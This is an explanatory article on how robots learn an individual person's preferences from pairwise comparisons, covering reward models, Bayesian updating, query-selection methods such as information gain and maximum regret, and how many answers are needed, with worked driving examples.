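# Learning one person's preferences over robot behaviour from a few comparisons, and how those preferences differ between people

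## What does it mean to learn a person's preferences over robot behaviour?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods that robots use to infer how a particular person wants a task done. Most often the robot shows the person two ways of doing the task and asks which is better. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slow lorry. It can pass quickly and leave a narrow gap, or pass slowly and leave a wide one, and both are safe. A commuter who is late for work wants the quick pass, but her father, who borrows the car the next day, wants the wide one. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar split among human drivers, some of whom value efficiency and feel comfortable close to other cars, while others keep a long distance or brake early when someone merges in front of them.

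To suit both passengers, the car needs a description of what each one wants, in a form it can compute with, and a way to get that description from a few answers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) applies this approach to problems including simulated driving, household robots and lower-body exoskeletons.

### Trajectories, features and rewards

Roboticists call one complete run of robot behaviour a trajectory. Here, it is the whole manoeuvre from pulling out behind the lorry to settling back into the lane. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as average speed or distance to the nearest car. Designers usually choose the features by hand. Sadigh (2017) used five for a simulated car in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*: closeness to the edge of the road, position within the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. In *Asking Smarter Questions*,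 Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee and measured its distance to a laptop, its distance to a person, its height above the table and how upright the cup stayed.

Write φ(A) for the list of feature values of trajectory A. The standard model gives the trajectory a reward, a single number that stands for how much the person likes it:

R(A) = w·φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + …

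The numbers w₁, w₂ and so on are the reward weights, which set how much each feature counts for this person and whether it raises or lowers the reward. Suppose the car measures only speed and gap, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The quick pass has speed 0.8 and gap 0.2; the wide pass has speed 0.3 and gap 0.9. If the commuter's weights are 3 for speed and 1 for gap, the quick pass scores 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6 and the wide pass scores 1.8. With her father's weights of 1 and 3, the quick pass scores 1.4 and the wide pass scores 3.0.

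In most of this literature, learning a person's preferences means estimating the weights w. To act on these weights, the car also needs a policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. The natural policy is to look for the feasible trajectory with the highest estimated reward.

A weighted sum is a strong assumption. It implies that the commuter will trade three units of gap for one unit of speed however narrow the gap already is, but hardly anyone would make that trade with a lorry inches away. Designers address this by making the features nonlinear while keeping the weighted sum. Sadigh's feature for the edge of the road, for instance, rises steeply as the car nears the edge and is almost flat elsewhere. Designers keep the sum for a practical reason. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, in *APReL*, a software library for these methods, describe linearity as a common assumption that keeps the statistics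 tractable.

### Why ask for comparisons?

The older way to estimate w is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm searches for weights that would make the demonstration a good one. This works badly when people cannot demonstrate what they want. Few people can coordinate the seven joints of a typical robot arm, and Bıyık also points to clumsy remote controls and limited human attention.

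A demonstration of how someone drives may not show how that person wants to be driven. Basu and colleagues tested this with 15 students, who drove a simulated route and later returned as passengers in a simulated autonomous car. The car drove parts of the route in four styles: the student's own (disguised by new scenery), an aggressive style, a defensive style, and another participant's style. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to believe that the style they preferred was their own, which in general it was not. The sample was small and mostly under 25, and the participants sat at a table facing a projection screen, so they did not feel the acceleration a real passenger would. Still, the result is evidence against having a car simply copy its owner's driving.

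In a comparison query, a person sees two trajectories and says which one they prefer. Researchers use these queries instead of numerical scores because it is hard to say whether a lane change deserves a 6 or a 7 for safety, and Bıyık and colleagues note that ratings put a higher cognitive load on people than comparisons do.

How much effort comparisons save is less clear than the argument suggests. Merker and colleagues gave the NASA workload questionnaire to 12 people who answered comparison queries, and compared their scores with those of another 12 who had corrected a robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the hand guidance. Overall workload was 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the hand guidance, but chance could easily produce a difference that size in such small groups, and most of it came from physical demand. The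 study therefore offers no good evidence that comparisons take less mental effort.

The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration records what the person did at every moment. For this reason, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons alone "very inefficient" and combine comparisons with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*.

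### The choice model

People do not always pick the trajectory with the higher reward. They misjudge distances, lose concentration, or face two options that they like about equally. A choice model states how probable each answer is, given the person's weights. Nearly all the work on robot preferences uses the logistic form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(φ(A) − φ(B))))

The features affect the predicted choice only through the difference between the two trajectories, so the car can't learn how much the gap matters by asking about two passes with the same gap. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the option with higher reward. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they come closer to picking the higher-reward option every time.

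For the commuter, the quick pass scores 0.8 higher than the wide one. With β = 1, the predicted chance that she chooses it is 69 per cent, and with β = 5 it is 98 per cent. For her father, with β = 1, it is 17 per cent. The model therefore assumes that people make more mistakes when the options score closer together. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, and a β of zero means the person did not consider that feature when answering.

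Only the product of β and w appears in the formula, so no number of answers can separate β from the scale of w. A commuter with weights (3, 1) and β = 2 answers every query with the same probabilities as a commuter with weights (6, 2) and β = 1. The answers can determine the direction of w, which in this example means that speed counts three times as much as gap and that both count in favour.

Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Sadigh's formula has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1, and limits w to a length of at most 1 because stretching w never changes which option the person prefers. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) does the same. This reasoning is exact only for someone who never errs. For someone who does, length still matters within the limit, because a short w describes a person who answers almost at random and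 a longer w describes a more consistent person. Once β is fixed, an algorithm can estimate the length of w, but that length mixes how much a person cares with how carefully they answer, which causes problems when comparing people.

### Three standards of success

The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the estimated ones. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their length, as it should. Published scores are not always comparable. Sadigh takes the cosine for every candidate w and averages the results, while Bıyık and Sadigh average the candidates first and then take one cosine, which usually gives a higher figure when the candidates are widely spread. Two people who disagree can still have weights with a middling alignment score. The commuter and her father disagree about the lorry, but their weights have a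 cosine of 0.6 because both like speed and space.

Held-out likelihood instead measures how well the estimated weights predict the person's answers, and it doesn't require knowing the true weights. The experimenter sets aside some of the answers, estimates the weights w from the rest, and computes the probability the choice model gives to the held-out answers. Guessing by coin flip would score 0.5 per answer.

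Regret is the reward a person loses when the robot chooses its behaviour to optimise the estimated weights instead of the true ones. When nobody knows the true weights, researchers ask the person to rate the resulting behaviour.

These measures can disagree, even in the two-feature example. The table shows this for the commuter's true weights and two wrong estimates, with β = 1. The last column is for a wider road, where the car can pass at speed 0.8 with a gap of either 0.2 or 0.6.

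| Weights (speed, gap) | Alignment score | Probability given to her choice of the quick pass | Pass the car chooses | Regret | Regret on the wider road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), true | 1.00 | 0.69 | quick | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 0.80 | 0.90 | quick | 0 | 0.4 |
| (4, 3) | 0.95 | 0.48 | wide | 0.8 | 0 |

The estimate (3, −1) has the wrong sign on the gap, so it describes someone who enjoys near misses. Behind the lorry, the car still does exactly what the commuter wants, because speed determines the choice there. The estimate (4, 3) is closer to the true weights by angle but gets that manoeuvre wrong. On the wider road, where the car loses no speed by keeping its distance, (4, 3) gets the manoeuvre right, while (3, −1) makes the car pass close to the lorry with no gain in speed. Good behaviour in one situation is therefore weak evidence about the weights, which matter most when the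 robot meets choices unlike the ones it learned from. The third column shows that the wrong-signed weights also predict this single answer better than the true ones do, so a held-out test needs varied questions to be informative.

The distinction affects how people design methods and how one should read their results. Bıyık and colleagues separate techniques that learn the reward function from those that only find the best trajectory, and report that the latter need less data for their narrower goal. Merker and colleagues say that their method improves "reward recovery", but they measured the true reward of the trajectories that ranked highest under the estimated weights. That is a measure of behaviour, and (3, −1) would pass such a test behind the lorry.

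### Assigned and own preferences

Alignment and regret both require the true weights, which nobody can look up for a real person. In simulation, the experimenter chooses the weights w, and a program answers the queries according to them. With human participants, one solution is an assigned preference, which the experimenter tells the participant to act on so that the right answer is known.

In their coffee study, Merker and colleagues assigned preferences to 12 participants, telling them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and the person. They also showed participants three trajectories chosen under the true weights, to convey how much each goal counted. Each participant then answered 10 queries for each of two tasks under each of four versions of the method. *CRED* (2026), a study of how to generate queries, used six queries per task and likewise compared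 the learned reward with a known one. It reports a few outliers in a tabletop task and suggests that some participants may not have followed the instructions. A weakness of assigning preferences is that a bad estimate may reflect either a failure of the algorithm or a participant who acted on something other than the assigned preference. This design also cannot show that people differ, because everyone has the same target and any spread in the estimates is error.

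A participant's own preference is what they personally want. Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people for their own preferences about a simulated car and a machine that tosses a ball towards two baskets. There are no known true weights to compare the learned weights with, but researchers can test whether the learned weights predict further answers, or whether people like the resulting behaviour. Sadigh tested the second by asking participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, driving optimised for their learned weights and for slightly and greatly altered versions of them. Including the slightly altered weights makes this a fairly demanding test. But a high rating does not show that the car fitted one person in particular, since weights that suit nearly everybody would also be rated highly.

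### From 2011 to 2017

Learning from comparisons entered robotics partly through swarms, where nobody could show a small robot what to do because nobody knew what each robot should do. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) proposed a loop in which the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm fits a linear score to the rankings, and the robot searches for a new policy that scores well without repeating what the expert has already seen. The features were the share of time the robot spent in various combinations of sensor and motor readings, rather than speed or clearance. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when it used the rankings without a learned score. No human ranked policies in these tests. In the maze, a rule replaced the expert, favouring whichever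 policy came closer to the goal or got there sooner.

A year later the same researchers published *APRIL* (2012), which made the learning active, so that the robot chose what to show based on what it expected to learn. The other forerunners that Bıyık and Sadigh cite include a 2012 Bayesian method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli for learning from comparisons of trajectories.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form that most later studies share. It combined the linear reward and the logistic choice model with queries that the computer constructs from scratch. Each query shows two continuous trajectories for a car, in traffic that the algorithm also designs. The algorithm chooses queries by volume removal, which favours questions whose answers rule out as many candidate weights as possible. In a user study, each participant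 started from a reference set of weights and answered 10 queries about their own preferences, and the driving produced by the learned weights was rated more highly. Sadigh's dissertation adds that most participants ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator. The study therefore does not yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car.

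## How does a robot infer a person's weights and decide what to ask next?

While it is still asking questions, a robot that learns from comparisons keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights w. Each answer shifts probability towards the candidates that made that answer likely. The prior is the distribution before the first question, and the posterior is the distribution after some answers.

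When the robot knows nothing about the person, the standard prior makes every w of length at most 1 equally likely. The robot picks a pair of trajectories, the person chooses one, and the robot updates the posterior and uses it to pick the next pair. At the end of the session, the robot usually averages the posterior into a single w and plans with it.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the car tracks speed and clearance (the gap to the lorry), and only four kinds of passenger exist. Each has a w of length 1, pointing at 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees, where 0 means caring only about speed and 90 means caring only about clearance. A passenger at 30 degrees gives speed 1.7 times as much weight as clearance. The car starts with a probability of 0.25 for each kind, and β is 2.

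The car shows the passenger two passes. Option A is one unit faster than option B but has one unit less clearance, and the passenger picks A. Using Bayes' rule, the car multiplies the prior probability of each kind of passenger by the chance that such a passenger would pick A, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Direction of w | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of picking A | Prior × chance | Posterior |
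|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.220 | 0.44 |
| 30° | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.169 | 0.34 |
| 60° | −0.37 | 0.32 | 0.081 | 0.16 |
| 90° | −1.00 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.06 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.5, so the car doubles each entry to get the posterior. The average of the four vectors pointed at 45 degrees before the question and now points at about 24 degrees.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p summed over the candidates, measures the remaining uncertainty. It is 2 bits for four equally likely candidates and about 1.72 bits after the answer, so the answer gave about 0.28 bit. A passenger who never erred would have given a full bit, because picking A would have ruled out 60 and 90 degrees. But a passenger at 60 degrees picks A about a third of the time, and the car has to allow for that.

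How much the car learns depends heavily on which question it asks next. Showing the same pair again would give 0.19 bit of information on average. Offering one unit of speed for three units of clearance would give 0.49 bit, because most of the remaining doubt is between 0 and 30 degrees, and passengers at those two angles tend to answer this question differently. Active query selection is the search for informative questions like this one.

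### Sampling from the posterior

A table can hold four candidates, but real weights vary continuously and there are usually more than two of them, so nobody can list every w or compute the total to divide by. Bıyık and Sadigh instead represent the posterior by 1,000 samples, which they draw with an adaptive version of the Metropolis algorithm.

The algorithm takes a random walk through the space of weights. At each step it proposes a w′ near its current w and computes how probable w′ is relative to w, given all the answers so far. The unknown total cancels in this ratio. If w′ is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is less probable, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays at w. In the example, the walk would take a proposed step from 0 to 30 degrees 77 per cent of the time, and would always take a proposed step back. Over a long walk, the time spent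 around each w matches its posterior probability. The adaptive version adjusts its steps to the shape of the samples it has already drawn.

To speed up the walk, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic curve with a simpler one. It assigns a likelihood of 1 to any w that agrees with the answer, and a likelihood that falls exponentially with the size of the disagreement to any w that doesn't. In the example, the posteriors would be 0.38, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.05, so the car could no longer infer from this answer that 0 degrees is likelier than 30.

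### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by how much volume the answer would remove. The volume is the sum of the probabilities before the car rescales them, which is the total of the fourth column in the table. It starts at 1, and the passenger's answer reduced it to 0.5. In general, an answer reduces the volume to that answer's average probability over the current posterior.

The car does not know the answer in advance, so it looks for the pair with the largest guaranteed removal:

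max over pairs of min{ E[1 − P(A preferred)], E[1 − P(B preferred)] }

Here E is the average over the current posterior. The two removals add up to 1, so the smaller one cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 when both answers are equally likely under that posterior. Volume removal therefore selects the question whose answer is hardest for the car to predict.

Choosing one question at a time like this ignores how questions work together, but finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. Bıyık and Sadigh restate a guarantee that the one-at-a-time approach removes at least 1 − ε of the volume the best possible strategy would remove, if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To remove 95 per cent of that volume, the car needs at most three times as many questions, because ln 20 is about 3. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes no more volume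 late in a session than it would have removed earlier. Bıyık and Sadigh build their own version on this guarantee, assuming that people answer exactly as the choice model predicts and ignoring errors from sampling and from an optimiser that misses the best pair.

A more serious problem is that a robot can remove volume without learning anything about the passenger. Suppose the car shows two identical passes. Every passenger picks A with probability 0.5, so each 0.25 in the prior becomes 0.125 and half the volume disappears. After rescaling, the posterior equals the prior. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that a query with identical options always achieves the maximum score under volume removal. A robot could therefore satisfy the guarantee by asking only such questions, even though its posterior would never change.

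The method worked in practice because the optimisation problem has many local peaks, and software usually stops at one of them before reaching this useless maximum. The method still tends to produce pairs that look alike. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches for plates at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, when nothing is known about which speed the person likes. Volume removal cuts the range in half by having the person choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Hardly anyone could see the difference, so the answer would be close to random.

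### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume with the expected fall in entropy, the quantity that came to 0.28 bit in the worked example. They write it in a form that shows why it avoids pairs that look alike:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given w)]

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The subtracted term is the person's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the robot knew w exactly. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer, but its answer is hard for the robot to predict. The next table compares four pairs under the example's starting prior.

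| Option A compared with option B | Guaranteed volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 unit faster, 1 unit less clearance | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 units faster, 3 units less clearance | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 unit faster, 1 unit more clearance | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

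Volume removal cannot distinguish the top three rows, while information gain ranks them in the order a sensible interviewer would. Neither method would select the last pair, because A is better on both counts and nearly everyone would pick it. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal and has a guarantee of the same form, but about information.

The calculation takes the person's uncertainty from the choice model, so its accuracy depends on the assumed β. If the passenger's true β were 0.5 instead of 2, the question in the second row would yield about 0.025 bit, less than a tenth of the car's estimate. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the choice model being accurate.

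They compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, each with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights. Information gain raised the alignment score faster on all four. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain, between 2.8 and 3.5 per run compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. But picking questions at random led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. Much of the difference between the two methods' error counts therefore comes from how hard the volume-removal questions were.

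A more recent simulation found a larger benefit from choosing questions well. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates that reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10 per cent took 958 answers with random questions, 563 with questions chosen by information gain, and 413 with a new rule called Boundary Lookahead. Noisier answers raised all these counts but increased the relative advantage of chosen questions over random ones. The study also found that well-chosen questions cannot make up for a reward model too simple to represent what the person wants.

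#### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with people, who answered according to their own preferences. Fifteen participants compared trajectories of a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and twelve did the same with a real Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm. Each person first ranked the features, to encourage consistent answers, and then answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced each question.

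On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier to answer on all three tasks. They also said less often that they could not tell the two options apart, though this difference was statistically significant only for the car and the ball-tosser, not for the Fetch arm. At the end of the two simulated tasks, they watched one trajectory optimised for the weights from each method, and on average they preferred the one from information gain. This is evidence of better behaviour, which matters more to a user than easy questions. But the study did not test random questions, which, given the simulation results, might have felt nearly as easy.

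The robot can also handle hard questions by letting people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add this answer to the choice model with a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. Under the model with δ = 1, someone who sees two identical options will say "about equal" 46 per cent of the time and otherwise choose each option equally often. With the extra answer, a pair of identical options is also no longer the best question under volume removal. In simulation, the extra answer reduced wrong answers and sped up learning for both methods, even when the robot had to estimate δ along with the weights.

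#### When should the robot stop?

Each question takes some of the person's time and patience. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the information gain of every candidate question, and the robot stops asking when the result is negative even for the best one. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 bit. After the first answer in the example, repeating the same pair would gain only 0.19 bit, so it would not be worth asking, but the question that offers one unit of speed for three units of clearance still would be.

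They present this stopping rule as optimal. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a list of further questions can't reveal more than the sum of what each would reveal alone, and if even the best question isn't worth asking, neither is the whole list. That argument holds for a list fixed in advance. A robot that picks each question after hearing the previous answer can sometimes do better, because an answer that reveals little by itself may show which follow-up would be very informative. Robots do choose questions this way in practice, so the rule is a reasonable heuristic that may occasionally stop too early.

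A designer also has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time. Bıyık and colleagues set this value by checking when the alignment score levelled off for 100 simulated people, then tested it on 100 others. The stopping rule ended the questions near the best point on all four tasks. With real people, a designer would have to use held-out likelihood instead of the alignment score.

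### Asking only about what changes behaviour

Information gain measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about w, whether or not that uncertainty affects what the robot does. For example, a question that separates the commuter's true weights (3, 1) from (3, −1), where the second weight has the wrong sign, can have a high information gain even though the car makes the same quick pass behind the lorry with either set of weights.

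*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) therefore selects questions by regret. The robot takes two candidate weights, computes the best trajectory for each, and works out each trajectory's regret, which is how badly it would serve a person with the other weights. It adds the two regrets, multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of both candidates, and shows the person the pair of trajectories with the highest score. In the paper's driving experiments, regret is the fraction of the best possible reward that the person loses. With the lorry, the quick pass gives the father 1.4 instead of 3.0, a regret of 0.53, and the wide pass gives the commuter 1.8 instead of 2.6, a regret of 0.31. If all the candidates are equally likely, that pair's score is proportional to the sum of the regrets, 0.84. The pair for (3, 1) and (3, −1) scores zero, because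 both weights lead to the same trajectory.

Bıyık points out that this method needs less computation than information gain because the robot does not have to average over possible answers. But each option must be the best trajectory for somebody, so the robot needs a reliable planner to find them.

Wilde and colleagues compared their method, maximum regret, with information gain in 200 simulated runs per task. In a driving task with four features, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but the two methods produced equally good trajectories. With more driving features, three-quarters of the maximum-regret runs were close to the best possible trajectory by the eighth question, while information gain improved little after the sixth. In a third task, a mobile robot with 19 weights crossed a building, and maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions.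 This last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the robot had only 5 to 32 sampled paths to choose between, depending on the start and goal, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 32 possibilities.

The maximum-regret questions should also be easy to answer, since the options differ a lot in reward. In the four-feature task, the simulated person's answers matched their weights 94 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for information-gain questions. Wilde and colleagues did not run a study with people.

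Differences that don't affect the current task may still matter in later ones, as on the wider road. Wilde and colleagues tested how well their results carried over by moving the other car in the four-feature task. Regret in the original scenario predicted regret in the new ones well (a correlation of 0.92), but error in the weights predicted it poorly (0.28). In the mobile-robot task, neither measure predicted regret in new scenarios, because each weight described one area of the building and a route through one area gave no information about the others. Maximum regret therefore suits a robot whose future tasks involve the same trade-offs as the task it asked about.

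Newer methods make explicit the choice between learning weights and finding good behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has one selection rule for learning the reward and another for producing a good policy. The policy rule comes with a bound on regret, which the paper describes as the first in its setting. The experiments tested both rules in small grid worlds, where an expert demonstrated or labelled the right actions instead of comparing trajectories. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) combines two aims in a single rule with an adjustable setting, α. At α = 1 the system picks comparisons between options that already look strong, and at α = 0 it picks the comparisons whose outcomes are most uncertain.

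### Batches of questions

After every answer, the robot has to sample the posterior again and search for a new pair while the person waits. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) measured this delay on four simulated tasks. When the robot built each pair from scratch, the delay averaged 36 seconds per question for the car and 146 seconds for a swimming robot. A person answering twenty questions would wait between 12 and 49 minutes.

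Their solution is to choose ten questions at once. The robot updates the posterior only after the person has answered all ten, which reduces the average wait to between 2.9 and 3.7 seconds per question. The person waits about half a minute and then answers ten questions without a pause. But the robot cannot use the earlier answers in a batch to choose the later questions, so it generally needs more questions to learn the same amount.

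The ten individually most informative questions make a poor batch because they tend to be very similar. Checking every possible batch is impractical, since even a shortlist of 200 candidates contains about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets of ten. Biyik and colleagues compare several shortcuts. Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and drops the less informative one until ten remain. Medoid selection groups similar questions into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. A variant clusters only the questions at the outer edge of the shortlist, which makes the batch more varied.

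The method that did best overall uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. For a batch of two questions with information gains g₁ and g₂ and similarity s, the score is proportional to g₁²g₂²(1 − s²). Two identical questions have s = 1 and score zero, however informative each is alone. The robot builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the score most. In tests with 100 sets of true weights per task, this method learned fastest on every task except a lunar lander, where successive elimination was fastest. The simulated people in these tests never made mistakes, so the results do not show whether the ranking holds with noisy answers.

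The timings exaggerate the benefit of batching. The one-at-a-time method had to design new trajectories, while the batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs generated beforehand. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison, but argue that batching would still save time because the robot samples and scores candidates only once every ten questions. Designing trajectories from scratch also worked badly in the ball-tossing and lunar-lander tasks, where the batch method learned more per question as well as per minute. In these two tasks, the ready-made pool of questions may have helped more than batching did.

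Bıyık and Sadigh also prove a weak guarantee for two of their batch methods. These methods remove 1 − ε of the volume that the best strategy removes, after b ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. For batches of ten and 95 per cent of the volume, that is thirty times as many. The proof counts only the best question in each batch, so actual performance should be much better. Researchers can also divide a batch among several people, but only if those people want the same thing, which makes this unsuitable for fitting a robot to one person.

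### Starting from a better prior

If a robot has already seen the person demonstrate the task, the natural prior is the posterior from those demonstrations. This prior misleads the robot when the person paid attention to only some of the features. For example, someone focused on carrying a mug carefully past a laptop may pass close to a colleague without intending to show a preference. The robot then infers that distance to people hardly matters and uses its early questions to correct that mistake.

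Merker and colleagues change the prior but keep the same selection rule. Their earlier method identifies which features the person demonstrated well, which the person neglected, and which are irrelevant. The new method keeps the learned weights for the well-demonstrated features, discards those for the neglected features, and holds the irrelevant weights near zero. Almost all the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so selecting pairs by information gain produces pairs that differ in those features.

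In simulation, this prior raised the true reward of the robot's top-ranked trajectories by an average of 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten, compared with the uncorrected prior. It also did better than keeping the misleading prior and only aiming questions at the neglected features. If the diagnosis is wrong, however, the robot discards a weight it had already learned well and starts with a worse estimate. The study with 12 participants also found a clear improvement, but the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the study did not test the effect of a wrong one.

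Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about and ask them to focus on it. This improved the results further, and participants found the questions easier. In simulation, however, when the person had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. People who look only at the distance to a colleague never reveal how much distance they would give up to keep the mug more upright. Some participants noticed this, and one said they preferred to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features as the robot learns, but they have not yet tried this.

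### Neural reward models

Every method so far relies on a short list of features. A neural network can instead compute the reward directly from the robot's state, so designers don't have to choose features, but it has thousands of weights rather than a handful. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A Gaussian posterior over them needs a covariance matrix with more than 16 million entries, which describe how uncertainty about each weight relates to uncertainty about every other.

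Researchers usually get round this by training several networks separately and treating their disagreement as uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep one network and restrict how it can change. They write its parameters as

θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is a starting network, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix A translates changes in z into changes across the whole network. To build A, they train the network briefly on a small set of initial answers and keep the main directions in which its parameters moved. A random matrix also works if z is long enough, and then the robot can begin without any initial answers. The covariance matrix for z has 40,000 entries.

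After each answer, the robot updates the posterior over z with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an uncertain quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the answer, then uses a straight-line approximation to the choice model to shift its estimate of z in proportion to the prediction error. It needs only the newest answer, whereas the competing methods retrain on all previous ones. The robot can then draw 100 samples of z, turn each into a full network, and compute information gain in the usual way.

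Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, with a program answering 60 questions for each. Their method matched or beat four alternatives at predicting held-out answers and ran about five times as fast as training separate networks. Information gain was the only one of the three selection rules that did at least as well as random questions for all five methods. The Gaussian has a single peak, so it suits one person's preferences better than a mixture of different people's. None of the methods predicted answers from a crowd of human annotators well.

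Better prediction did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the active methods performed similarly, matching policies trained on the true reward or doing slightly worse.

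## How many answers does it take?

However well a robot chooses its questions, it needs a minimum number of answers to learn a person's weights. A counting argument gives roughly that minimum. N yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^N different sequences, and the robot settles on one estimate of the weights for each sequence, so it can reach at most 2^N different estimates.

Suppose a designer wants an alignment score of at least 0.95, which allows an angle of about 18 degrees between the true weights and the estimate. With four features, any one estimate is that close to only 0.67 per cent of all possible directions. The robot therefore needs about 150 estimates to have one that close for everybody. Seven answers can distinguish only 128 estimates, so the robot needs at least eight answers.

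Picking out one direction out of 150 takes 7.2 bits of information, so eight answers would be enough only if the person made no mistakes and every question split the remaining candidates evenly. The answer in the earlier worked example gave 0.28 bit, and at that rate the robot needs about 26 answers. That rate is not especially pessimistic, since a person who picks the lower-reward trajectory on one question in five, whatever the question, also gives at most 0.28 bit per answer.

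The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of features, with the same target of 0.95.

| Features | Share of directions that one estimate covers | Fewest error-free answers | Answers at 0.28 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 in 150 | 8 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 in 540 | 10 | 32 |
| 8 | 1 in 23,000 | 15 | 52 |
| 19 | 1 in 13 billion | 34 | 120 |

The number of directions to tell apart grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of answers needed grows only linearly, because each answer can halve the remaining directions. Each extra feature requires a little under two more error-free answers, or six to seven more if each answer gives 0.28 bit. Raising the target alignment score also adds fairly few answers. With four features, a score of 0.99 requires at least 11 error-free answers instead of 8.

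A robot needs fewer answers if it starts with some information about the person. If the designer knows in advance whether each of the four features is good or bad for everyone, only a sixteenth of the directions remain, and the minimum falls from eight answers to four. The robot also needs fewer answers if it only has to behave well, not learn the weights accurately. The mobile robot that Wilde and colleagues simulated had 19 weights but found the best path in nearly all runs after five answers. It cannot have recovered the weights by then, since that takes at least 34 answers.

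In practice, a robot may need many more answers than the minimum because it can show a person only trajectories it can physically carry out, and often no two of these make the ideal question. Sadigh tested how much this matters by letting the algorithms use any difference in features, without having to find two driveable trajectories that produced it. The algorithms learned better overall. Choosing questions actively still helped, but building them from scratch no longer had any advantage over picking from a ready-made set.

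### What simulated people can show

A learning curve plots the accuracy of the estimated weights against the number of answers. Researchers usually draw these curves with simulated people, whose true weights they know.

The number of answers needed varies a great deal. Sadigh simulated a driver whose reward had five features and who always picked the trajectory with the higher reward. The posterior settled close to the true weights after 200 answers, twenty times the minimum in the table. Biyik and colleagues ran their batch methods for 60 to 90 answers, also error-free. *CRED* needed far fewer. In a spacecraft-landing game with two features, its estimates passed 95 per cent accuracy within 4 answers, close to the minimum from the counting argument. It took 10 answers to pass 95 per cent when a robot arm carried coffee over a cluttered table. In a delivery task with several kinds of road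 surface, it took about 16 answers and ended at 91 per cent.

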